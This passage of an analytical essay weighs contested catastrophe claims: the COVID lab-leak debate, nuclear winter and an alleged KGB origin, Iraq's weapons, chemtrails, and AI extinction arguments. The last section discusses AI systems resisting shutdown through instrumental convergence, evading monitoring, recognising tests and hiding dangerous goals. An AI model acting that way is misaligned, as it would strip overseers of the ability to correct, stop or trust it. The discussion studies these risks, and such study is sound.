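That same month, PolitiFact withdrew a September 2020 fact-check in which it had given its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to a Chinese virologist's claim that the virus was man-made. It had relied on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and it now noted that other experts disputed this. On 26 May President Biden announced that he had ordered an intelligence review, and Facebook lifted its ban the same day. The Washington Post then removed the words "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" from its story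 about Cotton, explaining that nobody had determined the origin of the virus in 2020 or since.

These changes did not follow a discovery that made a leak much more likely. Facebook's announcement cited "ongoing investigations" and the advice of public health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) linked the change to Biden's order. The hypothesis became respectable mainly because more well-regarded people were willing to discuss it, and a filter that depends on authorities will respond to their willingness as readily as to evidence.

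### Where the evidence stands

The best evidence for an animal origin comes from Wuhan's Huanan market, where traders sold live wild mammals. In two 2022 studies in Science, Worobey and others mapped the earliest known cases and found that they clustered around the market, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Garry told the 2023 hearing that even patients who neither worked nor shopped there tended to live nearby, and that no such cluster surrounded the institute. Samples that tested positive for the virus were concentrated in the corner of the market with the live mammals. The stall with the most positive samples also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs and civets, and a 2024 study in Cell placed susceptible animals and the virus in the same small area.

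A 2025 study by Jonathan Pekar, Worobey and others compared the COVID-19 virus's genome with those of its relatives. It suggests that both this virus and the original SARS virus passed from bats to wild mammals in southwest China, and that traders then carried infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets, as Ara reports.

But nobody has found an infected animal from the market or identified the first human case. The WHO advisory group thinks the market could have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. The closest known bat viruses, from China and Laos, are also too distantly related to be the direct source.

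Worobey estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that the virus came from a laboratory and the cluster at the market was a coincidence. The argument behind that number might contain a mistake, which is the objection Ord and colleagues raised about particle colliders. For someone who starts by thinking the market and the laboratory equally likely, a 1-in-10,000 chance of seeing this pattern after a leak would lower the probability of a leak from 50% to about 0.01%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the pattern would have appeared whatever the source, for example because doctors searched for cases mainly around the market, the probability falls only to about 9%. The market evidence still counts heavily against a leak, but how heavily depends mostly on how far one trusts the data on early cases.

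Intelligence agencies are more divided than virologists. As of 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an animal, all with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it announced that it considered a research-related origin more likely, also with low confidence. Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to judge the question, because they may share sources and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The WHO group asked for the data behind the American assessments and did not get it.

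When the Energy Department's view became public in 2023, some news outlets treated it as proof that the two explanations were equally plausible. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, who had worked on one of the market studies, called this a misrepresentation, according to Michigan Public (2023). She pointed out that the department had published no new information. Some reporters who had dismissed the hypothesis too quickly in 2020 may have promoted it too quickly in 2023.

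The WHO group published its own assessment in June 2025. Its members thought spillover from animals had the best scientific support, and found no evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation. They could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. Marietjie Venter, who chaired the group, said the accident hypothesis "could not be investigated or excluded", according to Health Policy Watch. Four members asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and one of them resigned.

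China has not provided the staff health records and biosafety documents that the WHO requested from the Wuhan laboratories. It has also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets (WHO, 2025). This secrecy does little to show whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, though some people take it as a sign of guilt. A government that wanted to avoid blame could hide evidence of either origin. The secrecy does make the lack of direct evidence for an accident less reassuring than it would be after an open inspection.

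In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of about 77% and a research accident about 21%. These averages depend on which experts are surveyed, but an expert who thinks an accident has a one-in-five chance can't reasonably call it either a conspiracy theory or an established fact.

No new sample or record settled the question in 2026. At a Senate hearing in July, Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to answer questions about the pandemic's origin. The committee voted along party lines in early August to hold him in contempt, according to Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026). Ashish Jha, who favoured a natural origin while coordinating Biden's COVID-19 response, now said that "it probably was a lab leak", but that nobody in the United States knew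 for sure.

### Was the early dismissal a mistake?

The Washington Post's 2020 headline was wrong because nobody had debunked the possibility that Cotton raised. Cotton himself had said that a natural origin was more likely. Dismissing an accidental leak was a wrongful dismissal on the evidence available in February 2020, and later proof that a raccoon dog had infected a trader at the market would not change that.

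The evidence then for a laboratory accident included earlier escapes of the SARS virus and the presence in the same city of a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. The evidence against it included the many early cases linked to the market and the history of coronaviruses passing from animals to people. A reasonable person might have put the chance of an accident at 5% or 20%, and either figure would have justified a funded study on the illustrative costs given earlier. The study was also somewhat urgent, because blood samples and laboratory records are easier to lose as time passes. However, a more careful letter in The Lancet might not have persuaded China to open the laboratory, so it is uncertain how much practical harm the mistake did.

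This criticism doesn't apply to every dismissal. The evidence supported doubting that the virus was a weapon and thinking it unlikely to have been engineered. Facebook's rule targeted a claim that most experts still reject, but the company was wrong to call the claim "debunked" and remove it when "unsupported" would have been accurate.

People can also read too much into the corrections, which are almost no evidence that a leak happened. Scientists in Europe and America had no access to the Wuhan laboratory, so they would probably have dismissed a leak just as readily whether or not it had happened. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless opens its account of the "true origins" of COVID-19 with the Nature Medicine paper and officials' repeated use of it. That is evidence of how officials treated the hypothesis, not of where the virus came from.

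*COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (University of Sydney, 2025), written by some of the same scientists as that paper, makes the opposite mistake again. It complains of false balance in the coverage, with some justification, because the published evidence favours an animal origin. But "conspiracies" is a poor word for a debate that includes the possibility of an accident, which the WHO's advisers couldn't exclude.

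The first serious failure was to take the absence of any sign of engineering in the genome as evidence that the virus did not come from a laboratory. The later checks weren't independent enough to catch this error, because the Lancet signatories cited an early version of the Nature Medicine paper, reporters cited the signatories, and Fauci cited the finished paper. A reporter could have found the error by asking a virologist whether the genome would look any different if a researcher had caught the virus from a bat.

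Careful wording was possible at the time. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, in their summary of *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, wrote that the virus's features were "likely" natural, and that genomes alone could not settle whether those features had evolved in animals or in people after the virus spilled over. Even they took the spillover itself for granted. More careful wording would not have given the weapon story any support, and none of the alternatives below would have needed a correction since:

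| Who | What they published | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet signatories | Condemnation of "conspiracy theories" about a non-natural origin | "We have seen no good evidence that anyone made this virus. We do not yet know how it first infected people." |
| Andersen and colleagues | No "laboratory-based scenario is plausible" | "We think engineering is improbable. The genome cannot show whether a natural virus escaped from a laboratory." |
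| Washington Post | Cotton repeats a "debunked" conspiracy theory | "Senator asks whether outbreak began in laboratory; scientists think an animal source is more likely" |
| Facebook | Removal of "man-made" claims as "debunked" | A note on the post: "Most experts doubt that people made this virus. Its origin is still under investigation." |

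## Nuclear winter, Iraq's weapons and chemtrails

In early 2020, scientists and journalists treated a possible accident as an alleged plot. Critics of nuclear winter, by contrast, justified ignoring a scientific warning by claiming that enemy spies had invented it.

### The warning about smoke

In December 1983 the journal Science published a paper by five American scientists warning that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. The paper became known as TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Some of the reasoning came from studying Mars, where dust storms warm the upper air and cool the ground. The group added smoke to its calculations after Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in the journal Ambio in 1982 that smoke from burning cities and forests could block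 sunlight.

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010, summarises the nuclear winter findings. In the main scenario, 10,400 weapons put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. For more than a week, less than 5% of the usual sunlight reaches the ground at northern mid-latitudes. Temperatures on land fall by up to 30°C and stay below freezing for about three months.

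The amount of smoke was the weakest part of the calculation, and the CIA thought it could vary by a factor of ten or more. Such an error matters a great deal because light fades exponentially as smoke thickens. If τ is the optical depth, which is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^−τ:

| Smoke, compared with a thick pall | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
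|---|---|---|
| The full amount | 3 | 5% |
| One third | 1 | 37% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

TTAPS also used a one-dimensional model, which represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. Later models that included the oceans, which hold a lot of heat, gave a temperature drop of around 10°C. Some critics argued that rain would wash out much of the smoke within two weeks.

These were good criticisms of the size of the effect, but a much smaller effect could still be a disaster. The CIA noted that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cold might badly damage crops in some areas. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by only about 1°C on average, but frosts ruined harvests in Europe and the United States the following year.

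Many of the attacks were on Sagan himself. He had described nuclear winter in Parade, a popular magazine, almost two months before the paper appeared in Science. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that he drew criticism from conservatives who supported nuclear weapons and from scientists who resented his using his fame for advocacy. The physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer", but Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that Teller argued that too much was uncertain and didn't directly contradict the finding that the climate might cool. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember, according to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016).

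Rathjens had some grounds for complaint about Sagan's publicity, although it had no bearing on how much smoke a burning city produces. Sagan co-wrote a companion paper in Science that said human extinction "cannot be excluded", and readers of Parade could not judge how much depended on a guess about smoke.

### The story of the Soviet plot

The claim that Soviet intelligence invented nuclear winter comes mainly from Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000. The journalist Pete Earley published his account in the 2007 book *Comrade J*. Tretyakov said the KGB, the Soviet security service, ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to write a report that would frighten Western Europeans into refusing American Pershing missiles. He said that scientists then claimed to have modelled how much dirt and debris a nuclear attack on Germany would throw into the air, and that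 the KGB spread their findings in the West.

The science writer Matt Ridley, who retold the story in The Times of London, says Tretyakov was relying on what colleagues had told him and on research he had done at a Russian spy school. Ridley concedes that the colleagues may have exaggerated their own role.

Others told the story with more certainty. The FBI's white paper for universities, *Higher Education and National Security* (2011), stated that the KGB "had the report published in a Swedish journal". In a 2011 post of the same title, a blogger checked this against Earley's book and found that the book says the KGB spread the findings covertly instead of publishing them in a scientific journal. The FBI may have confused the alleged report with Crutzen and Birks's paper in *Ambio*, which the book also mentions. By 2025, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream*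 was presenting the KGB's role as established fact, without giving a source.

The FBI paper and Ridley's newspaper column both relied on Tretyakov's account, and the Estonian intelligence report contains nothing a reader can check, so the three are not independent confirmations.

The dates also contradict the story that nuclear winter was a Soviet hoax. The CIA had a strong motive to expose such a hoax. Its analysts, who had debriefed a recent Soviet defector who was a scientist, concluded that Soviet research on nuclear winter began in 1983 and came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". The leading Soviet researcher, Vladimir Aleksandrov, had studied climate modelling in the United States from 1978. His group probably got its basic data in April 1983, when scientists met in Boston to review the TTAPS work, and it presented its first report that August, the year after Crutzen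 and Birks published.

Vitalii Tsygichko, a former Soviet military analyst, told an interviewer in 1990–91 that military scientists had studied the climatic effects of nuclear war in the early 1970s, but that their superiors had ignored the work or kept it secret. That does not fit well with a plan to frighten the West. The alleged KGB report was also about dirt and debris, whereas smoke accounted for up to 90% of the lost sunlight in the TTAPS scenario.

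The Soviet Union did run a propaganda campaign about nuclear winter, which the CIA described as large and well coordinated, with foreign scientists as its main audience. Soviet researchers assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, compared with 100–300 million in the American study, and reported a temperature drop of about 40°C over the United States. They admitted errors in private but kept to the official line in public. Some Western supporters of the theory mistakenly cited the Soviet results as independent confirmation, although the models and data were largely American.

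Soviet officials exaggerated the danger of nuclear winter for political ends, but there is no good evidence that they invented it. The Estonian service also says that Russia planned to revive fears of nuclear winter in 2025 to discourage military aid to Ukraine. That may well be right, but it would not show that the danger is imaginary, because propagandists can use real dangers too.

Even proof that the KGB had originated the theory wouldn't have refuted it, because other people could repeat the calculation. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory where Teller worked, did a similar calculation for an internal study in 1983. They found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C and cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90%, according to an account republished by Portside (2024) from the National Security Archive, a research group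 that collects declassified documents. The laboratory may have made some of the same doubtful assumptions about smoke, but KGB influence is an unlikely explanation for its results. Critics of warnings about AI have likewise focused on who is giving them and why.

### What scientists think now

Ridley writes that the nuclear winter theory was "effectively dead" by 1986. He quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who thought the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the first studies had become extremely improbable. Rejecting those conclusions does not rule out famine, however. In *Nuclear Winter* (1986), the GAO, the US government's audit office, called the theory plausible but with numerous uncertainties. A 1988 study by several government agencies projected "severe disruption" of food production, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

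From 2007, scientists at universities and civilian agencies used newer climate models to study the question again. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate enough to do harm, and that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could cool it by as much as the last ice age did. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* presents the modern estimate of a single-digit drop in temperature as a retreat from the original estimate of about −25°C. The comparison is misleading because the modern figure is for a war between India and Pakistan, while Sagan's prediction of darkness at noon was for a war between the superpowers.

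The National Academies wrote *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after Congress asked for a new review. The committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model, using 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but ran no climate models itself. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have. It also thought that a country at war was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

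Ross reports that existing studies largely agree that the world will cool substantially if a lot of soot reaches the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. Rain and settling remove particles from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere particles can stay for years. To predict how high the smoke would rise, researchers need to know what modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how hot the fires would get, and they have poor data on all three. The fires of the Second World War may be a bad guide because building materials and fire safety have changed.

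The committee found relatively large uncertainties about fires and smoke, and about how societies would respond. It recommended running several models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

Ross points out that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He attributes much of this split to the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear force, though he accepts that some of their criticisms are sound. His explanation could be right, but, like the attacks on Sagan, it doesn't help anyone predict how high the smoke would rise. The Livermore study of 1983 also shows that scientists at a weapons laboratory can reach a conclusion that is awkward for their employer.

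### Iraq's weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. This claim about a catastrophic threat was also a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, since it implied that Iraqi officials were working together to conceal the weapons. Few people called it one, because it came from governments. A test that flags conflict with the official account would have flagged the people who doubted the claim, not the claim itself.

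It was reasonable to suspect Iraq of having banned weapons. It had built chemical weapons and had a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Saddam at first tried to conceal the whole nuclear programme, according to SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. Charles Duelfer, who led the group that searched for the weapons after the invasion, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported. Iraq's ability to restart the nuclear programme had decayed since then.

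Duelfer's report concluded that Saddam wanted to end the international sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons, according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry. So the prewar claim was partly right about Saddam's ambitions but badly wrong about what he had. Duelfer said in PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) that American analysts had few sources inside Iraq and lacked "ground truth".

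On 26 May 2004, the New York Times published an editors' note admitting that it had often failed to tell readers how thin the evidence about Iraq's weapons was. The problematic articles had relied at least partly on Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown, according to Democracy Now!'s *New York Times Admits Iraq WMD Coverage Was Problematic*. One article featured an Iraqi "scientist" who later described himself as a military intelligence official. The New York Times (2004) conceded that it had never followed up on whether he was telling the truth.

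The editors also wrote that American officials had often eagerly confirmed what the exiles said, and that the administration later admitted it had believed some of the exiles' misinformation. A reporter who heard a story from an exile and then from an official might therefore have had only one source.

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has the weapons. An exile who wants a war has a 90% chance of describing them if they exist and a 60% chance if they don't. One such account raises the editor's estimate to 60%, and three independent accounts raise it to about 77%. But if the second and third accounts come from officials repeating the first exile, the estimate should stay at 60%, however senior the officials are.

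The editors also regretted not re-examining the claims when evidence failed to emerge. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the invasion without finding stockpiles. If they had a 70% chance of finding any large stockpile, their failure to find one should have lowered even the 77% estimate to about 50%. Iraq was good at hiding things, as supporters of the war could reply, but that only weakened the evidence from the failed searches.

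The Times's public editor, Daniel Okrent, was harsher than its editors. He wrote that anyone who read the paper between September 2002 and June 2003 would have had the "unmistakable" impression that Saddam had a frightening arsenal or was acquiring one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) quotes his column.

People still argue about whether American and British leaders deliberately deceived the public or mostly deceived themselves. Either way, the newspaper made a mistake, because its reporters could have asked how the officials knew. They had good reason to ask more than once, given the harm a war would do if the threat turned out not to exist.

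### Chemtrails

The white lines behind aircraft are contrails, which form when water vapour from the engines freezes into ice crystals. In dry air they vanish quickly, but in cold, humid air they can spread out and last for hours. People who believe in chemtrails think the lasting ones contain chemicals that a government or other group is secretly spraying, perhaps to control the weather or poison people.

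Nearly 17% of people in an international survey thought a secret spraying programme was real or partly real, according to Shearer and colleagues (2016) in *Quantifying expert consensus against the existence of a secret, large-scale atmospheric spraying program*. For their own survey, they asked 77 scientists who studied either contrails or the dust and pollution that settle out of the air whether they had come across evidence of such a programme, and 76 said no. The exception was a geochemist who had seen unusually high levels of barium in the air of a remote area.

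The scientists also examined the photographs and the chemical tests of air, soil and water that believers cite most often. *Quantifying Expert Consensus Against Covert Geoengineering / Chemtrails* reports that all the contrail experts and all but one of the geochemists saw nothing suspicious in them. The survey is more useful than a simple poll because the experts were judging specific evidence. The absence of other evidence is also informative, since anything aircraft sprayed over whole countries would have to come down, and some of these geochemists spend their careers measuring such deposits. One odd barium reading would justify taking another sample, but it is far too little to establish a worldwide programme.

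Chemtrails are harder to discuss than a faked moon landing because some scientists do propose spraying particles into the sky. In the best-known form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect some sunlight into space, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. Crutzen, who had helped to start the research on nuclear winter, argued in 2006 that scientists should study the idea. Supporters think it could cool the planet quickly, while opponents worry that it could disturb rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and that temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped suddenly.

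They argue about this in public, in journals and at conferences. There has even been some spraying on a very small scale. A private company, Make Sunsets, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been reviewing its activities, according to The Daily Climate's *Zeldin releases EPA data on contrails and solar geoengineering*.

The proposals also poorly match the trails people see. Particles last for years only if they reach the stratosphere, so researchers usually consider releasing them at about 20 kilometres, roughly twice as high as airliners fly. Spraying from a passenger jet would do little to cool the planet, since most of the particles would soon return to the ground.

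Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner found that about 60% of social media discussion of geoengineering was conspiratorial. Someone who searches online for the risks of geoengineering is therefore likely to find false claims about chemtrails, and anyone who raises those risks may sound like they believe in chemtrails.

State laws have made this confusion worse. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida passed a similar ban in 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Both laws cover real activities, such as cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles to encourage rain. Legislators could vote for the same text because they distrust companies like Make Sunsets or because they believe airliners are poisoning the state.

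Florida also requires public airports to report aircraft equipped for weather modification, and lets residents report suspected violations. Residents often see contrails but almost never see a real release of sulphur dioxide, so nearly all sincere reports will probably be about contrails. Believers could present a large number of reports as official evidence, even though it would show only that many people had seen contrails.

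The EPA published separate sets of web pages on contrails and geoengineering on 10 July 2025, shortly after deadly floods in Texas had set off rumours of weather tampering. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that Americans had "legitimate questions" about both (EPA, 2025). *Zeldin confronts furor over weather tampering, vows 'total transparency'* (Bogardus and Borst, 2025) quotes him as promising to meet such concerns "head on" instead of dismissing them as baseless conspiracies.

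According to NOTUS, an American news site, the pages say that people use the word "chemtrails" to claim "inaccurately" that ordinary contrails are a deliberate release of dangerous substances. The pages also cover the possible harms of reflecting sunlight, which the campaign group SilverLining (2025) noted with approval. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the announcement as the end of a "Deep State Omerta" about "mass poisoning", which is nearly the opposite of what the pages say.

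Zeldin was right to answer the question, since ridiculing it would not have explained how contrails form. But his announcement promised "total transparency" on contrails and geoengineering together, which could easily suggest that the government had been hiding something about each. He could have said first that airliners are not spraying chemicals, then that a few people do want to cool the planet with particles and that the EPA was looking into one company that had started trying.

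## AI catastrophe arguments under scientific scrutiny

Scientists could check each step of the nuclear winter theory, from burning cities to smoke, cold and failed harvests, whatever they thought of Carl Sagan. Researchers can already test some steps in the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, but others are forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

### The argument in four steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two routes from AI to human extinction. One is accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen that spreads easily and resists treatment. The other, which gets more attention, involves an AI system that pursues goals of its own. It runs roughly as follows:

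1. People build AI systems that are more capable than people at almost everything.
2. At least one of these systems has goals that differ from what people want.
3. People try to correct the system or switch it off, and fail.
4. The system pursues its goals in a way that kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently powerless.

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that AI could overtake people quickly, because a machine good at designing machines could keep improving itself. Its goals could go wrong because it is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

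People might fail to switch off an AI system because of what researchers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. A system built to cure a disease would therefore have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, even if it didn't hate them or fear death. To explain how such a system could cause a disaster, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's point that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many other resources that the system might want.

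These arguments do not require people to conspire, although some critics have called belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) a conspiracy theory. AGI means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

| Step | What researchers can test now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More capable systems | How well AI does on benchmarks and real work | Whether it will overtake people at almost everything, and how fast |
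| Different goals | Whether models do things their developers didn't want | Whether far more capable models would have lasting goals of their own |
| Loss of control | Whether models evade monitoring or resist shutdown in experiments | Whether they could defeat people who were trying hard to stop them |
| Disaster | Almost nothing | Whether people would survive losing control |

A small disagreement about one step can make a large difference to the result. If someone gives the steps chances of 80%, 40%, 30% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster by this route is about 5%. Another person might agree about everything except loss of control, and put that at 3% instead of 30%. That person ends up at about 0.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

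### From the margins to official reports

In the 2000s the argument circulated mainly among a small group of researchers and bloggers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the point about instrumental goals at a 2008 conference on AGI, and Bostrom made the full case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Many more people took notice of AI catastrophe arguments in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. The same month, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (reproduced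 in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The statement gave no mechanism or probability, so it is evidence that informed people were worried but doesn't help anyone check whether they were right.

An international panel of experts then examined the question for governments in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This would require much more capable systems that also used their abilities to undermine control. The panel reported that some experts thought this implausible, some likely, and others only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. There was broad agreement that the AI of the time couldn't cause such a scenario, according to a passage quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research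 Priorities* (2025).

The next edition of the panel's report, in February 2026, reached the same conclusion about the systems of that time, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but described growing evidence of the abilities needed for one. Developers have since released stronger models.

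The claim took longer to reach politicians. According to Fortune (2026), it stayed largely out of the US Senate until September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

Neil Levy's test, whether a claim conflicts with the views of the relevant experts, gives no clear answer for claims about AI extinction risk. Experts have studied the risk and disagree about it, so neither calling extinction a real possibility nor calling it very unlikely contradicts a consensus. Claiming that the models of early 2026 could already take over the world would have contradicted one.

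### What surveys of AI researchers show

The best-known estimate of catastrophic risk from AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

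About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so people who fear AI may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that ran it, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The strongest evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Overrepresentation of worried researchers therefore can't explain the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

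Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, objected that it never specified how extinction would happen. One respondent may have been thinking of an engineered virus and another of a rogue machine.

Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but a median more than 69 years later for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions are so similar that people with a worked-out view should have given much closer dates. Answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% across four versions of the question, but 5% is still better read as "unlikely, though far from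 negligible" than as a measurement.

A survey that Nature reported in April 2026 seems to contradict this. In O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk. The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in June and July 2024. Coders sorted the answers by hand:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
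|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "rogue AI taking over" as existential risk, but put worries about whether AI shares human values under alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The last three rows of the table add up to about 8%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories.

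The response rate was lower than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4.3%. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

The newest expert figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The median answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

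| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from 2023, because a catastrophe could kill 10% of people without causing extinction, and an AI takeover could leave humanity powerless without killing many people.

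Estimates of AI risk depend on who answers as well as what is asked. People who chose to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that experts who know least about AI safety worry least, but selection makes this finding hard to interpret too. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

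Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so 241 similar answers may contain little more information than one, as with the officials who repeated one Iraqi exile's story.

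### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk from AI as unscientific. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to reconstruct his reasoning, including unstated premises, from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their reconstruction, he holds that these arguments offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, that they are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also finds it contradictory to imagine an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to go wrong because of a bug or a rule it follows blindly.

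Andreessen is right that nobody can test the final step of the argument, that a superintelligent system would kill everyone. The same is true of mirror bacteria, but biologists can still investigate whether such an organism could feed itself or evade the immune system.

Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen's reasoning with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes several testable claims. He says that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, that a capable enough system could find security flaws, and that it would exploit them rather than ask people for help. His account would become less plausible if developers gave ever more capable models every chance to break out of test environments and the models never tried.

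An argument for AI catastrophe would become unfalsifiable if its proponent treated models' good behaviour in tests as proof that they were hiding their intentions. The worry about hiding has some basis, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently from how they would in real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

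When a model passes a safety test, the result should reassure even someone who expects deception, at least a little. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and safe models pass the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the researcher's estimate only to 28%. If the test is well disguised and a dangerous model would pass just 40% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 15%.

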